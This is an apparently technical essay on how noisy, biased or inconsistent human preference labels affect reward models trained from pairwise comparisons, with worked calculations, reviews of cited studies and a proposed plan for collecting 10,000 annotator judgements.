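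Flipped labels can change the order of the answers if the comparisons are uneven, because flips shrink large gaps more than small ones. Suppose answers A, B, C and D have true scores of 4, 3, 2 and 0, and people compare only A with D, B with C, and C with D. If 20% of the labels are flipped, the reward model scores A 1.32 above D, C 0.99 above D, and B 0.57 above C. That puts B 1.56 above D, so the model ranks B above A, and more labels on the same three pairs won't correct this.

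Flips also make the scores less precise. To estimate the gap between two evenly matched answers as precisely as without flips, a developer needs 2.8 times as many labels if 20% are flipped and 25 times as many if 40% are. If the true gap is 2, the developer needs 5.2 times as many labels at 20% flips.

Smaller gaps change the AI system less during training. In the objective that Liu and colleagues describe, a weight $\tau$ sets the penalty for drifting from earlier behaviour. For a gap of $d$, the best policy under this objective multiplies the odds of giving A instead of B by $e^{d/\tau}$. With $\tau = 1$, a gap of 2 multiplies those odds by 7.4, but a learned gap of 0.99 multiplies them by only 2.7. Because the gaps don't all shrink by the same factor, a developer can't fully compensate by weakening the penalty.

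Flip rates may also differ between prompts. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that people disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts. A gap of 2 on a prompt with 40% flips would then shrink to 0.31, while a gap of 1 on a prompt with 5% flips would shrink only to 0.89, so the AI system would gain more from the smaller improvement.

If the developer knows the flip rate, it is possible to correct for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes such a correction for direct preference optimisation, which trains an AI system on comparisons without a separate reward model. Let $L(A,B)$ be the penalty for fitting the label "A over B" badly. The corrected penalty is

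$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(A,B) - \varepsilon\,L(B,A)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Averaged over the random flips, this equals the penalty on the labels people meant to give. At a flip rate of 50%, the denominator is zero and the labels carry no information about preferences. According to the guide, most real flip rates are between 5% and 20%, and the correction is sensitive to errors within that range. If the developer assumes 20% but the real rate is 10%, a true gap of 1 is estimated as 1.44. With a true gap of 2, A wins 80.5% of the labels, but the assumed flip rate allows at most 80%, so there is no finite estimate.

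A developer who counted all reversals as flips would assume too high a flip rate and correct for the same variation twice, because the Bradley–Terry model already includes some reversals. When two answers' scores differ by 2, for example, it assigns a 12% probability to people choosing the lower-scoring one.

### Errors with a pattern can reverse the order

Suppose A is better than B by 0.5, but B is longer, and annotators treat the extra length as if it were worth 0.8. They choose A with probability $\sigma(0.5 - 0.8)$, or 43%. With 10,000 labels, B is practically certain to be chosen more often than A.

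A preference for one side of the screen is easier to deal with than a preference for length. If it is also worth 0.8 and A always appears on the less popular side, B wins as before. If A appears on each side half the time, people choose it 61% of the time on average, and the reward model learns a gap of 0.43 instead of 0.5. Randomising the sides turns a systematic error into something close to a random one. It doesn't do this for length, because the longer answer is longer on either side.

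A bias towards length can be reasonable, since a longer answer may contain more useful information. But *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found that reward models' scores correlated very strongly with length, which left other features with less influence. When the researchers trained AI systems against these reward models, the systems' scores rose little unless their answers got longer.

The wording of a question can have either kind of effect. Ghafouri and colleagues looked at how harmful people considered pairs of requests that differed in wording but, in the researchers' view, asked for the same thing. In one pair, about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart on a 100-point scale. The average ratings were still almost the same (48.2 and 49.3), because the differences cancelled out. In another pair, about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems,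 24% of people differed by more than 30 points, but the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. Individuals were about equally inconsistent on both pairs, yet only the reactor pair would give a model the wrong idea about which wording was worse. (One researcher decided which requests were equivalent, so some people may have seen a real difference.)

Taking the majority judgement of several people reduces random errors. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early paper on training AI to write summaries, labellers agreed with researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three labellers agreed with them 77% of the time. This is close to the 72% and 78% we would expect if everyone, including the researchers, had the same preferences and made independent random errors 17% of the time. But the agreement rates wouldn't show whether labellers and researchers shared a bias towards long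 summaries.

Labels are sometimes wrong more often than random guesses would be. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) examined human preferences between recordings of a simulated robot hand handling a pen, a task with a known correct score. The labels contradicted the score in 60% of comparisons in one dataset and 55% in the other. Random mistakes can't explain rates above 50%, unless the excess is due to chance. People probably judged the movements by something other than the official score, and a model that learned their preferences perfectly would agree with that score less often than one that guessed.

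### Adding errors on purpose

Researchers can measure the effect of flips by training the same model on labels with different amounts of added noise. Wu did this with the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Wu randomly swapped between 0% and 50% of the labels, trained two language models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, and tested their scores on 8,552 other pairs whose labels were unchanged.

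The average gap between chosen and rejected answers fell to half its original size at about 16% flips in the smaller model and 33% in the larger one. The formula above predicts that gaps halve by 25% flips at the latest, and sooner if they start out large. The smaller model fits this prediction, but the larger model's gap shrank more slowly than predicted. This may be because each model went through the data only once, so the scores may not have reached their best fit.

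Accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the model gave the chosen answer the higher score, hardly changed. With 10% flips, it fell by 0.9 percentage points in the smaller model, and it was still above 61% with 30% flips. We would expect this if flips shrink the gaps between scores but mostly preserve their order. However, the smaller model picked a different answer from the model without added flips on 11% of test pairs with 10% flips, and on 20% with 30% flips. Most of these changes cancelled out in the accuracy figure. Some would probably have happened anyway, because training a model twice rarely gives identical results.

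The test labels are also unreliable, so accuracy is an imprecise measure of a reward model. Wu's 50 human participants agreed with the dataset's labels only 56% of the time. If a fifth of the test labels are wrong at random, a reward model that orders 75% of pairs correctly will have a measured accuracy of 65%, the same as a model that orders 65% correctly and is tested on perfect labels.

Random errors by annotators can cause systematic errors in a reward model. Random flips made the smaller model rely more on length, even though they don't favour long answers. The correlation between its scores and the length of the answers rose from 0.16 without added flips to 0.29 with 30%. Perhaps the model can still learn a feature as simple as length when the labels are too noisy for it to learn anything subtler.

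Wu also swapped all the labels in the 30% of pairs where the score gap was smallest, and separately in the 30% where it was largest. Swapping the close pairs nearly destroyed what the models had learned, while swapping the clear pairs left it largely intact. People are least consistent on close pairs, but their errors should do less damage than Wu's swaps, because annotators who can't decide get only about half of such pairs wrong, whereas Wu swapped every one. The result is hard to explain. Wu suggests that the models learn mostly from close pairs, but in Bradley–Terry training, a wrong label on a clear pair shifts the scores more than a wrong label on a close one.

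To see how the errors would affect the choice of answers, Wu had another AI model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and took the one each reward model scored highest. The reward model without added flips then scored these picks. As the flip rate rose, the picks got worse, and at 50% they were no better than random ones. Yet the scores that the noisy reward models gave their own picks kept rising as there were more answers to choose from, so a developer who looked only at those scores would think the selection was working. Since the final scores also came from a reward model, we don't know how much worse people would have found the answers.

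Two other experiments had similar results. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* randomly flipped labels for four simulated walking tasks, and all the preference-based methods it tested did worse as the flip rate approached 50%. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) simulated comparisons with a known reward function. With noisier labels, the learned rewards led to worse choices on average, and results varied more from run to run.

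### Pairs from one ranked set

The calculations so far treat every label as a separate piece of evidence, which is often wrong because developers can get many labels from one task. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early AI system that learned from human preferences. Labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and the developers turned each ranking into all its possible pairs, which gave between 6 and 36 pairs per ranking.

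These 36 labels can't vary independently. Nine answers can be ranked in 362,880 ways, while 36 separate choices have about 69 billion possible outcomes. If a labeller misreads the best of the nine answers and puts it last, that one mistake makes 8 of the 36 labels wrong, and those 8 are consistent with one another, whereas eight separate mistakes on randomly chosen pairs would probably conflict with some of the correct labels.

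The developers first shuffled all the pairs into one dataset. Each answer to a nine-answer prompt appeared in eight different pairs, and the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data: it learned details of the training examples that didn't carry over to new ones. They solved this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together and averaging their penalties. Accuracy on new comparisons improved, and training took less computation because the model processed each answer only once. Averaging also gave a prompt with 36 pairs the same total weight as one with 6.

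This stopped the model from treating one labeller's ranking as 36 independent findings. It couldn't correct a wrong ranking, though, because the eight bad labels from a misread answer would still pull the scores in the same direction.

### Training on one label per pair

If each pair has only one label, the dataset can't contain reversed answers. If each prompt also has only two answers, it can't contain loops, in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. A dataset in which a fifth of the labels are careless clicks can then look the same as one in which every label is a firm preference.

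Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, analysed this kind of data with social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. They assume that a prompt has several answers and that exactly one person compares each pair. Different people may label different pairs, and the labels may form loops. The paper proves that if the labels fit a single ranking, Bradley–Terry training recovers it. If one answer beats all the others, it gets the highest score, even if the rest form loops. This works because training on such data orders the answers by number of wins.

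The guarantee applies to the recorded labels, which may not match what people prefer. Suppose three answers have the true order A, B, C, and each label is wrong 20% of the time. In 51% of cases, all three labels are right and the reward model learns the true order. In 33%, the labels form a wrong ranking, and the model learns that instead. In the remaining 16%, the labels form a loop and all three answers get the same score.

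A real reward model also learns from other prompts, and what it learns there can outweigh some of these errors. The theorem doesn't cover this, because it assumes the model can give each answer any score, regardless of what it has learned elsewhere. It also doesn't cover datasets in which some pairs are missing or appear more often than others. Xiao and colleagues cite earlier work showing that with unequal numbers of comparisons, training can produce an order that conflicts with the majority.

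Collecting more labels per pair can create a new problem when annotators disagree, because the reward model may give the highest score to an answer that most of them rank below another. Suppose three annotators rank the answers A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by three votes to two, but B beats C by five to none. Training on all 15 labels orders the answers by their average share of the votes, which is 60% for A and 70% for B, so B gets the highest score. Xiao and colleagues propose taking the majority vote on each pair before training, which puts A first.

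They present this as an improvement because A would win a vote against either alternative. But B is everyone's first or second choice, while two of the five annotators put A last, so it isn't obvious that A should win. The majority vote also discards the difference between a narrow result and a unanimous one, from which the reward model would otherwise learn how large the gap is.

### Are some labels not preferences at all?

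Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many labels don't reflect real preferences and that developers should find out which ones do before training on them. When they filtered out inconsistent annotators, the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of requests.

The data come from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful 150 requests to an AI were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five raters and took the majority verdict, with 50 as the dividing line. When they drew the panels only from the more consistent half of the raters, the verdict changed for 17 requests (11.3%). When they drew them only from the less consistent half, it changed for 11. The headline figure is probably the sum of the two, 28 of the 150 requests (18.7%), but only the first 17 changes came from filtering out the less consistent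 raters.

Any filter would likely have changed some verdicts, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline requests. Removing a random half of the raters would also have changed some, so part of the 11.3% may be unrelated to consistency.

How the study measured consistency is a bigger problem. Each person rated each request only once and made no pairwise comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues instead grouped the requests by theme and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. They took a ratio near 1 to suggest weak or absent preferences.

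But requests on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, and Li and colleagues wrote them to cover the whole range. Suppose someone rates five requests about hacking at 5, 25, 50, 75 and 95, exactly in order of harm, and would give the same ratings next week. If their ratings on other themes are just as spread out, their ratio will be about 1. The filter could remove this person even though their preferences are clear. So the 18.6% is weak evidence about the effect of people contradicting themselves.

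Ghafouri and colleagues had better data from PRISM, where some people rated the same answer more than once. They examined 44 cases in which two ratings of the same answer differed by at least 15 points. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes.

The researchers selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the cases show that large reversals happen, but not how often. The classification also depended on whether the researchers thought anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. All 18 greetings and similar exchanges were classified as non-attitudes, but a person might instead have been unsure how to use the scale, since a good greeting could deserve 100 for having no faults or 50 for being unremarkable.

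One reply to their argument is that reward models already allow for unstable judgements. The Bradley–Terry model is a random-utility model, meaning it treats each choice as a noisy sign of how much someone values the options. If people have no preference between two answers and pick one at random, each answer will get about half the labels, and the model will correctly learn a reward gap of zero.

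This reply works well for random guesses between answers that people find equally good, but less well for guesses caused by inattention, which can affect any pair. If annotators guess on 64% of all comparisons, the effect is the same as a 32% flip rate, and a true gap of 2 comes out as 0.56. The order of the answers stays the same if the comparisons are balanced, but the developer needs nearly eight times as many labels to compare close answers with the same precision.

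The reply fails when people without a preference all choose by the same rule. Suppose 60% of annotators have no preference between two answers and always pick the longer one. The other 40% choose the shorter answer 80% of the time. The shorter answer gets only 32% of the labels, so the reward model scores the longer one 0.75 higher, although most annotators with a preference favour the shorter one.

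Ghafouri and colleagues are right that a random-utility model alone can't separate such labels from real preferences. But filtering out inconsistent annotators would make the problem worse in this example, because people who care sometimes contradict themselves and people who always pick the longer answer never do. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown whether filtering or weighting annotators by their measures produces a better reward model.

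## How should preference comparisons be collected?

A developer who collects one judgement per pair can cover the most pairs on a given budget, but can't tell firm preferences from careless clicks. Repeats and linked pairs help distinguish the two, though each repeat uses a judgement that could have gone to a new pair. Suppose a developer can afford 10,000 judgements and wants both to train a reward model on them and to know how often the annotators would contradict themselves.

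### A plan for 10,000 judgements

One workable plan hires 200 annotators for 50 judgements each, in two sessions of 25 a few days apart.

| Use | Per annotator | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs, each shown once | 30 | 6,000 |
| Two linked triples, one per session | 6 | 1,200 |
| Four pairs for repetition, first showing | 4 | 800 |
| The same four pairs later in the first session | 4 | 800 |
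| The same four pairs in the second session | 4 | 800 |
| Attention checks | 2 | 400 |
| Total | 50 | 10,000 |

The software should draw the four repeated pairs at random from the whole pool, because a reversal rate from hand-picked pairs applies only to similar pairs. It gives each repeated pair to two annotators, so the 800 first showings cover 400 different pairs. A linked triple is three answers to one prompt, with each answer compared with the other two. The attention checks use two identical answers, as Qiu and colleagues' catch items did, so an attentive person should call them equal.

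*Skywork-Reward-V2* estimates that a human judgement costs between $0.10 and $0.70, so the whole plan would cost between $1,000 and $7,000. The work would take about 219 hours at 79 seconds per pair, the average for text in the experiment that compared text with speech. At the lowest price, annotators would earn less than $5 an hour, so a realistic budget is well above $1,000.

### How many repeats are enough?

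If the true reversal rate is $r$, and the developer wants a 95% interval of plus or minus $h$, the number of independent repeats is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, r(1-r)}{h^2}$$

For a rate of 15% and a margin of 3 percentage points, this is 3.84 × 0.1275 / 0.0009, or about 544.

Repeats from the same person are not independent, because some people reverse more than others. If each person answers $m$ repeats, and $\rho$ is the correlation between any two of them, the developer must multiply $n$ by $1 + (m-1)\rho$. A correlation of 0.05 means that people's reversal rates have a standard deviation of about 8 points around the average of 15%, and a correlation of 0.10 means about 11 points. This table shows how many repeats each annotator would have to answer, with the total in brackets:

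| Annotators | No correlation | Correlation 0.05 | Correlation 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11 (550) | 23 (1,150) | Impossible |
| 100 | 6 (600) | 8 (800) | 11 (1,100) |
| 200 | 3 (600) | 3 (600) | 4 (800) |

With 50 people and a correlation of 0.10, no number of repeats is enough, because they can never be equivalent to more than 50 / 0.10 = 500 independent repeats. The only solution is to hire more people, which is the main reason the plan uses 200 annotators. Its 800 repeats per session give a margin of error of 2.8 points. If annotators reverse 30% of their judgements, the margin would be 3.6 points at the same correlation.

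The repeats within the first session measure how often people reverse their choices over minutes, and those in the second session also capture any change in preference over days. Suppose the reversal rates are 12% and 18%. If errors are equally common in both sessions and preferences change on a share $c$ of pairs, the reversal rate rises from $r$ to $r + c(1-2r)$. The extra 6 points therefore imply that preferences changed on about 8% of pairs.

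Two annotators judge each repeated pair, so the developer can also compare how often two people disagree with how often one person reverses their own choice. If everyone had the same odds of choosing each answer, the two rates would be equal. Any extra disagreement between people comes from differences in what they prefer or how they read the question.

The triples need fewer judgements. Under the simplest error model, a 15% reversal rate produces loops in 7.5% of triples, and the plan's 400 triples would measure the loop rate to within about 2.7 percentage points at a correlation of 0.10. Little labelling effort is lost, since all 1,200 judgements are new training data. But each triple uses three judgements on one prompt, so a dataset made entirely of triples would cover a third as many prompts as one made of the same number of single pairs.

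### What do the repeats cost?

A repeated comparison still has some value as training data. If people reverse their answers 15% of the time and choose each side of the comparison about equally often, the correlation between someone's two answers to a pair is 1 − 2 × 0.15 = 0.70. Two answers to one pair then provide as much information as 2 / 1.70 = 1.18 answers to different pairs, so the second answer adds about 18% as much as a new pair would.

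By this reckoning, the plan's 10,000 judgements carry as much information about average preferences as 8,200 answers to separate pairs. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a formula that shows how small this loss is. To detect that people prefer one AI system to another with probability $0.5 + \delta$, a developer needs about

$$n \approx \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

judgements, for a 90% chance of success at the usual 5% significance level. If all the pairs compared the same two systems, 10,000 separate answers could detect a preference of 51.6%, and 8,200 could detect one of 51.8%. Shared tastes among one person's answers would weaken both figures.

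Lee suggests running a pilot of 30 to 100 judgements and putting the result into the sample-size formula. In one example, 56% of 50 people favour one system, which implies that the full study needs 731 judgements. But a pilot that small is a poor guide, because the 95% interval around 56% runs from about 42% to 70%, so the true requirement could be under 100 judgements or many thousands. Careless clicks also raise the requirement, from 731 to about 1,140 if 10% of answers are wrong.

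Lee also checked whether correlated answers could explain why so many comparisons are inconclusive, and found almost no effect in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between anonymous AI responses. But Lee tested only for correlation between votes on the same prompt, and few prompts appeared more than once. The test did not cover correlation between answers from the same annotator, which is what matters here.

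The remaining choice is whether to use each label on a new pair or on a second person's judgement of an old one. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) tested this with emotion labels. When the goal was to cover a broad range of items, spreading a fixed number of labels across more items beat concentrating them on fewer at all 15 budgets tested, and the difference was significant at 14 of them. The second extra label on an item improved predictions only about a third to two fifths as much as the first extra label did. Preferences may behave differently, but the result supports giving most pairs a single annotator and having more than one person judge the same pair mainly for measurement.

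Developers can also get more from a limited number of judgements by choosing informative pairs. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) found that picking pairs for the information they were expected to add produced better data when judgements were scarce. A developer could choose the 6,000 ordinary pairs this way. The repeated pairs and triples should still be chosen at random, or their reversal and loop rates will reflect the selection method.

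### How should the pairs appear on screen?

Each annotator sees the pairs in a separate random order, with at least 12 other pairs between a pair and its repeat and no two consecutive pairs from the same prompt. The evidence on order doesn't suggest that this will reduce contradictions, but separate orders prevent an item from biasing everyone's next judgement in the same way. The software also randomises which item appears on each side. It shows half of each person's repeats in the original layout and half swapped, which would reveal a difference in reversal rates between the two layouts of about 5 points or more.

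The software should time reading and deciding separately instead of recording one total per pair. Annotators can click a button when they have finished reading and are ready to choose, as the workers who judged web pages did. The software logs when the pair appeared, when the person clicked the button and when they answered, along with the length of both texts and any time the window was out of view. Questions about preference strength come after the choice, so they don't add to the decision time.

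| Choice | Basis |
|---|---|
| 200 annotators, four repeated pairs each | Statistical reasoning |
| Random selection of repeated pairs | Statistical reasoning |
| Two linked triples per annotator | Statistical reasoning |
| Mostly one annotator per pair | Experiment, but on emotion labels |
| A few uncounted practice pairs at the start | Experiment, but on consumer goods and public goods |
| Separate random order for each person | Experiment, but on labels and scores for single items |
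| Random sides, half the repeats swapped | Statistical reasoning |
| Twelve pairs between repeats | Neither |
| A few days between sessions | Neither |
| "Slightly better" and "clearly better" | Experiment, but with small samples of AI judgements |
| A tie option, then a question about leaning | Neither, as a combination |
| Separate log of decision time | Experiment, but on gambles and money |

The two timing choices without supporting evidence are based on convenience. Nobody has tested how long annotators take to forget a pair of AI answers, or how soon their preferences begin to change.

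### Should annotators have to choose?

Many interfaces have no tie option. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, argue that this hides an important distinction between being indifferent and being unable to decide. They start from internal pluralism, the idea that a person may hold several values that all have authority and can't always be traded off against one another. Someone who must choose between saving their mother and saving a thousand strangers isn't indifferent, but may still be unable to say which is right.

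In their model, each priority $j$ has a weight $\omega_j$ and favours one option by $\Delta_j$, which is positive for A and negative for B. Two sums then describe the comparison:

$$r = \sum_j \omega_j\,|\Delta_j|, \qquad \kappa = \sum_j \omega_j\,\Delta_j$$

$r$ measures how much is at stake, and $\kappa$ measures how far the balance favours A. If $r$ is below a threshold, the person is indifferent. If $r$ is above the threshold but $\kappa$ is small relative to $r$, the person is in conflict.

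Suppose an annotator gives equal weight to honesty and kindness, with both thresholds at 0.25. In one pair, A is much more honest (+0.8) and B is much kinder (−0.7), so $r$ is 0.75 and $\kappa$ is 0.05. In another, the answers are almost the same (+0.15 on honesty and −0.05 on kindness), so $r$ is 0.10 and $\kappa$ is again 0.05. The annotator is torn over the first pair and doesn't care about the second. A Bradley–Terry model uses only $\kappa$, so it treats the two pairs as identical.

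Flanigan and Si simulated people choosing between patients for a transplant. When undecided, the simulated people tossed a coin, followed their most important priority or picked the patient most like themselves. The weights learned from their choices were wrong by 14–24% of the largest possible error. Choices based on those weights lost only 0.5–2.6% of the value at stake on average, but the worst single choices lost 17–39%.

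Learning was also faster when the simulated people could report indecision. At one intermediate level of indecision, the error in the weights, on a scale that runs to 2, fell below 0.05 after about 25 answers. With forced choices it was still 0.16 after 100 answers, and discarding the undecided answers left it at 0.34. Asking people whether they were indifferent or in conflict made almost no difference to the speed of learning.

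These simulated people reported their indecision accurately. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might report indecision too often to avoid the effort of deciding, and that the benefit may be smaller when the software doesn't choose each question to be informative. Some evidence suggests that people's indecision is real. When Flanigan and Si reread interviews with 20 people who had talked through kidney decisions, 18 showed signs of indecision, such as arguing back and forth or saying that the choice was hard.

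One argument for forcing a choice is that training needs a decision, because an AI system has to give one answer and a reward model has to score one answer above the other. The small average losses in the simulation support this argument, as does the earlier finding that forced votes on web pages recovered slightly more information than ties did. Ties are also common when people can use them. They make up 26% of the judgements in MultiPref, the dataset on which Kaufmann and colleagues tested response times, and the researchers left them out of training. At that rate, the plan's 8,000 first judgements of real pairs would include about 2,100 ties.

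But a reward model can be trained without every annotator making a choice. Developers can count a tie as half a vote for each answer, which trains the model to give the two answers similar scores. They can also follow each tie with a second question, "If you had to choose, which would you pick?" This produces a preference to train on and keeps a record that the annotator was reluctant to choose. It should also discourage annotators from calling ties just to save effort, though no experiment has tested whether it does.

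Some preferences can't appear in a single comparison. Someone may want an AI system to use women and men equally often in its examples of doctors. Whether they prefer "she" or "he" in one answer then depends on all the others. Flanigan and Si show that such preferences can even produce loops when people must answer one pair at a time, and that neither a tie option nor a bigger budget would fix this. The developer would have to ask people about the pattern directly.

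### Pairs or lists?

Annotators could also judge several answers on one screen. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) compares six interfaces in a study written up in 2022. The 360 participants guided a system that summarised news articles or adjusted the colours of photos. Each person used one interface to rate one item, rate several, choose between two, or rank items in one of three ways.

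Screens with more options took longer, but in the summary task the time per item was about the same for pairs as for rankings that allowed ties. The paper reports the same for photos, but its statistics show a significant difference there. People who had to rank without ties ticked "I don't know" more often than people who could use ties, which suggests that removing the tie option doesn't remove the indecision.

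Ou and colleagues recommend a list in which people can also show how far apart the items are, but the case for it is weaker than they suggest. They say this interface led to the highest estimated satisfaction with the results, but in the summary task the difference from the other two rankings was not significant. They also excluded 275 of the 635 participants. Nobody judged the same screen twice, so the study can't show whether lists make people more consistent.

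Ranking a list of four answers yields six comparisons, but they all come from one reading and can't form a loop, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Lists therefore suit a developer who mainly wants cheap training data. The repeated comparisons and the triples should still be collected as pairs.

A compromise is to ask only for the best answer in a set. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) recommends larger sets when human judgements are scarce, since picking the best answer is easier than ranking them all. The paper says this takes at most $\log_2 N$ pairwise comparisons, rounded up, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament. Finding the best of eight answers takes seven comparisons over three rounds.

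### When does training clarify a judgement?

Developers can also try to change how annotators judge. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested three ways to do this, using a simple driving game, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. A vehicle lost a point for every move and gained one for each coin and 50 for reaching its goal. Participants learned these values and then compared pairs of short paths.

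People can sensibly compare two paths by the total points earned along each or by how far the driver's decisions fell short of the best possible ones. A path that collects a coin while heading away from the goal can win by the first rule and lose by the second. The researchers tried to get people to use one rule or the other, then compared how well that rule predicted their answers and a control group's.

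| Method | People per group | Moved towards points | Moved towards good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing each path's score under the rule | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching the rule | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching the rule, then switching to a new game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changing the question | 9 | Slightly | No clear effect |

The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" The alternatives asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" or reflected "better decision-making". In a version of the game with random tunnels, a question meant to promote a third rule moved people significantly towards the good-decisions rule instead, so new wording needs testing before use.

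Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that fatigue explains the failure in the new game. People who had learned the harder rule, which was about decisions, reported more trouble concentrating and following it. Teaching a rule also didn't always produce a better reward model. After people learned to count points, a model trained on their answers led to good driving less often than a model trained on the control group's answers.

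Most of these groups had nine or ten people, and the significance tests treat every answer as a separate observation. The p-values are therefore too low, because answers from the same person aren't independent. The 544 repeats from 50 annotators have the same problem. The experiments also measured whether people followed a rule, and nobody was asked the same question twice.

In the game, the researchers told people what everything was worth, so training could change only how they turned those values into an answer. Annotators who judge AI answers bring their own values. If they had taken "helpful" to mean "informative" and agree that it should include being correct, telling them so clarifies the question. If many of them like detail, telling them that shorter answers are better replaces their preference with the developer's. Both instructions would probably lower the reversal rate, so a lower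 rate doesn't show whether an instruction clarified the question or replaced the annotators' preferences.

A developer can get some evidence by asking a random group of untrained annotators the neutral question and comparing their answers with those of the trained group. If the trained group notices more factual errors, the training has helped them see errors that were already there. If the trained group mainly chooses differently on matters of taste, the developer should explain the rule to the untrained annotators and ask whether they would change their answers. Imposing a rule can still be legitimate, for example for safety, but the developer should then describe the labels as a record of policy.

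### The risk of discarding inconsistent annotators

Repeated pairs show which annotators reverse their judgements most often, and collectors may want to remove those people. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes a good case for using repeats to monitor annotators. The usual alternative is for an expert to check a sample of each person's work. Because many pairs of AI answers divide opinion, even an ideal check would need 100 to 500 judgements per annotator on three of the four datasets examined in the paper. Comparing annotators' judgements with their own earlier ones also avoids penalising them for unusual tastes.

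In their model, an annotator considers a share $\eta$ of the pairs carefully and tosses a coin for the rest. Even careful answers differ on a repeat with probability $\delta/2$. The chance that two answers match is then

$$P(\text{match}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta(1-\delta)}{2}$$

A reversal rate of 15% means that $\eta(1-\delta)$ is 0.70. That rate could come from someone who chooses at random for 30% of the pairs, or from someone who considers every pair carefully and finds many of them hard. Liu and colleagues expect $\delta$ to be small, but the repeats alone can't show whether it is.

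An annotator's reversal rate also depends on which pairs they happen to get. Suppose careful annotators reverse 50% of their answers on evenly matched pairs and 5% on the others. If 30% of one annotator's pairs are evenly matched, their reversal rate will be 18.5%. An equally careful colleague will have a rate of 9.5% if only 10% of their pairs are evenly matched.

The plan's four repeats per person are enough to measure the group's consistency, but far too few to measure each individual's or decide whom to remove. If the developer removed everyone with two or more reversals in the first session, about 11% of ordinary annotators with a 15% reversal rate would be removed, or 22 out of 200, while 31% of people who choose at random would stay. If each person had 20 repeats and the developer removed only those with more than six reversals, 2% of the ordinary annotators would be removed and 6%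 of the random choosers would stay.

People may also contradict themselves because they have learned something. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), annotators labelled techniques of social influence in texts, then labelled some of the texts again after practice. Their agreement with their own earlier labels averaged only 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect (0.51 for experts and 0.39 for non-experts). But according to the paper, perfect agreement would have ruled out any gain in competence.

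*The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) adds that labels can vary because an item is ambiguous or several answers are acceptable. Filtering out inconsistent annotators would then remove people who noticed this, as well as people whose values conflict. Bonuses for consistency could also backfire, because the easiest way to earn them is to follow a simple rule.

Other scoring methods also have weaknesses. *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (2025) combines annotators' agreement with themselves and with others, so it can mark down a consistent annotator with minority tastes. "Golden questions", which check people against prepared answers, are better at detecting inattention. However, *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) selects them with a reward model, which could favour annotators who share that model's biases.

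It is safer to attribute inconsistent answers to the pair until there is other evidence about the person. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) recommends reporting agreement within annotators as a measure of how stable the labels are, which doesn't require excluding anyone. A developer can remove only those inconsistent annotators who also fail the attention checks or choose answers with obvious factual errors. Even then, it is worth training the reward model with and without them, and once more with the same number of annotators removed at random instead.
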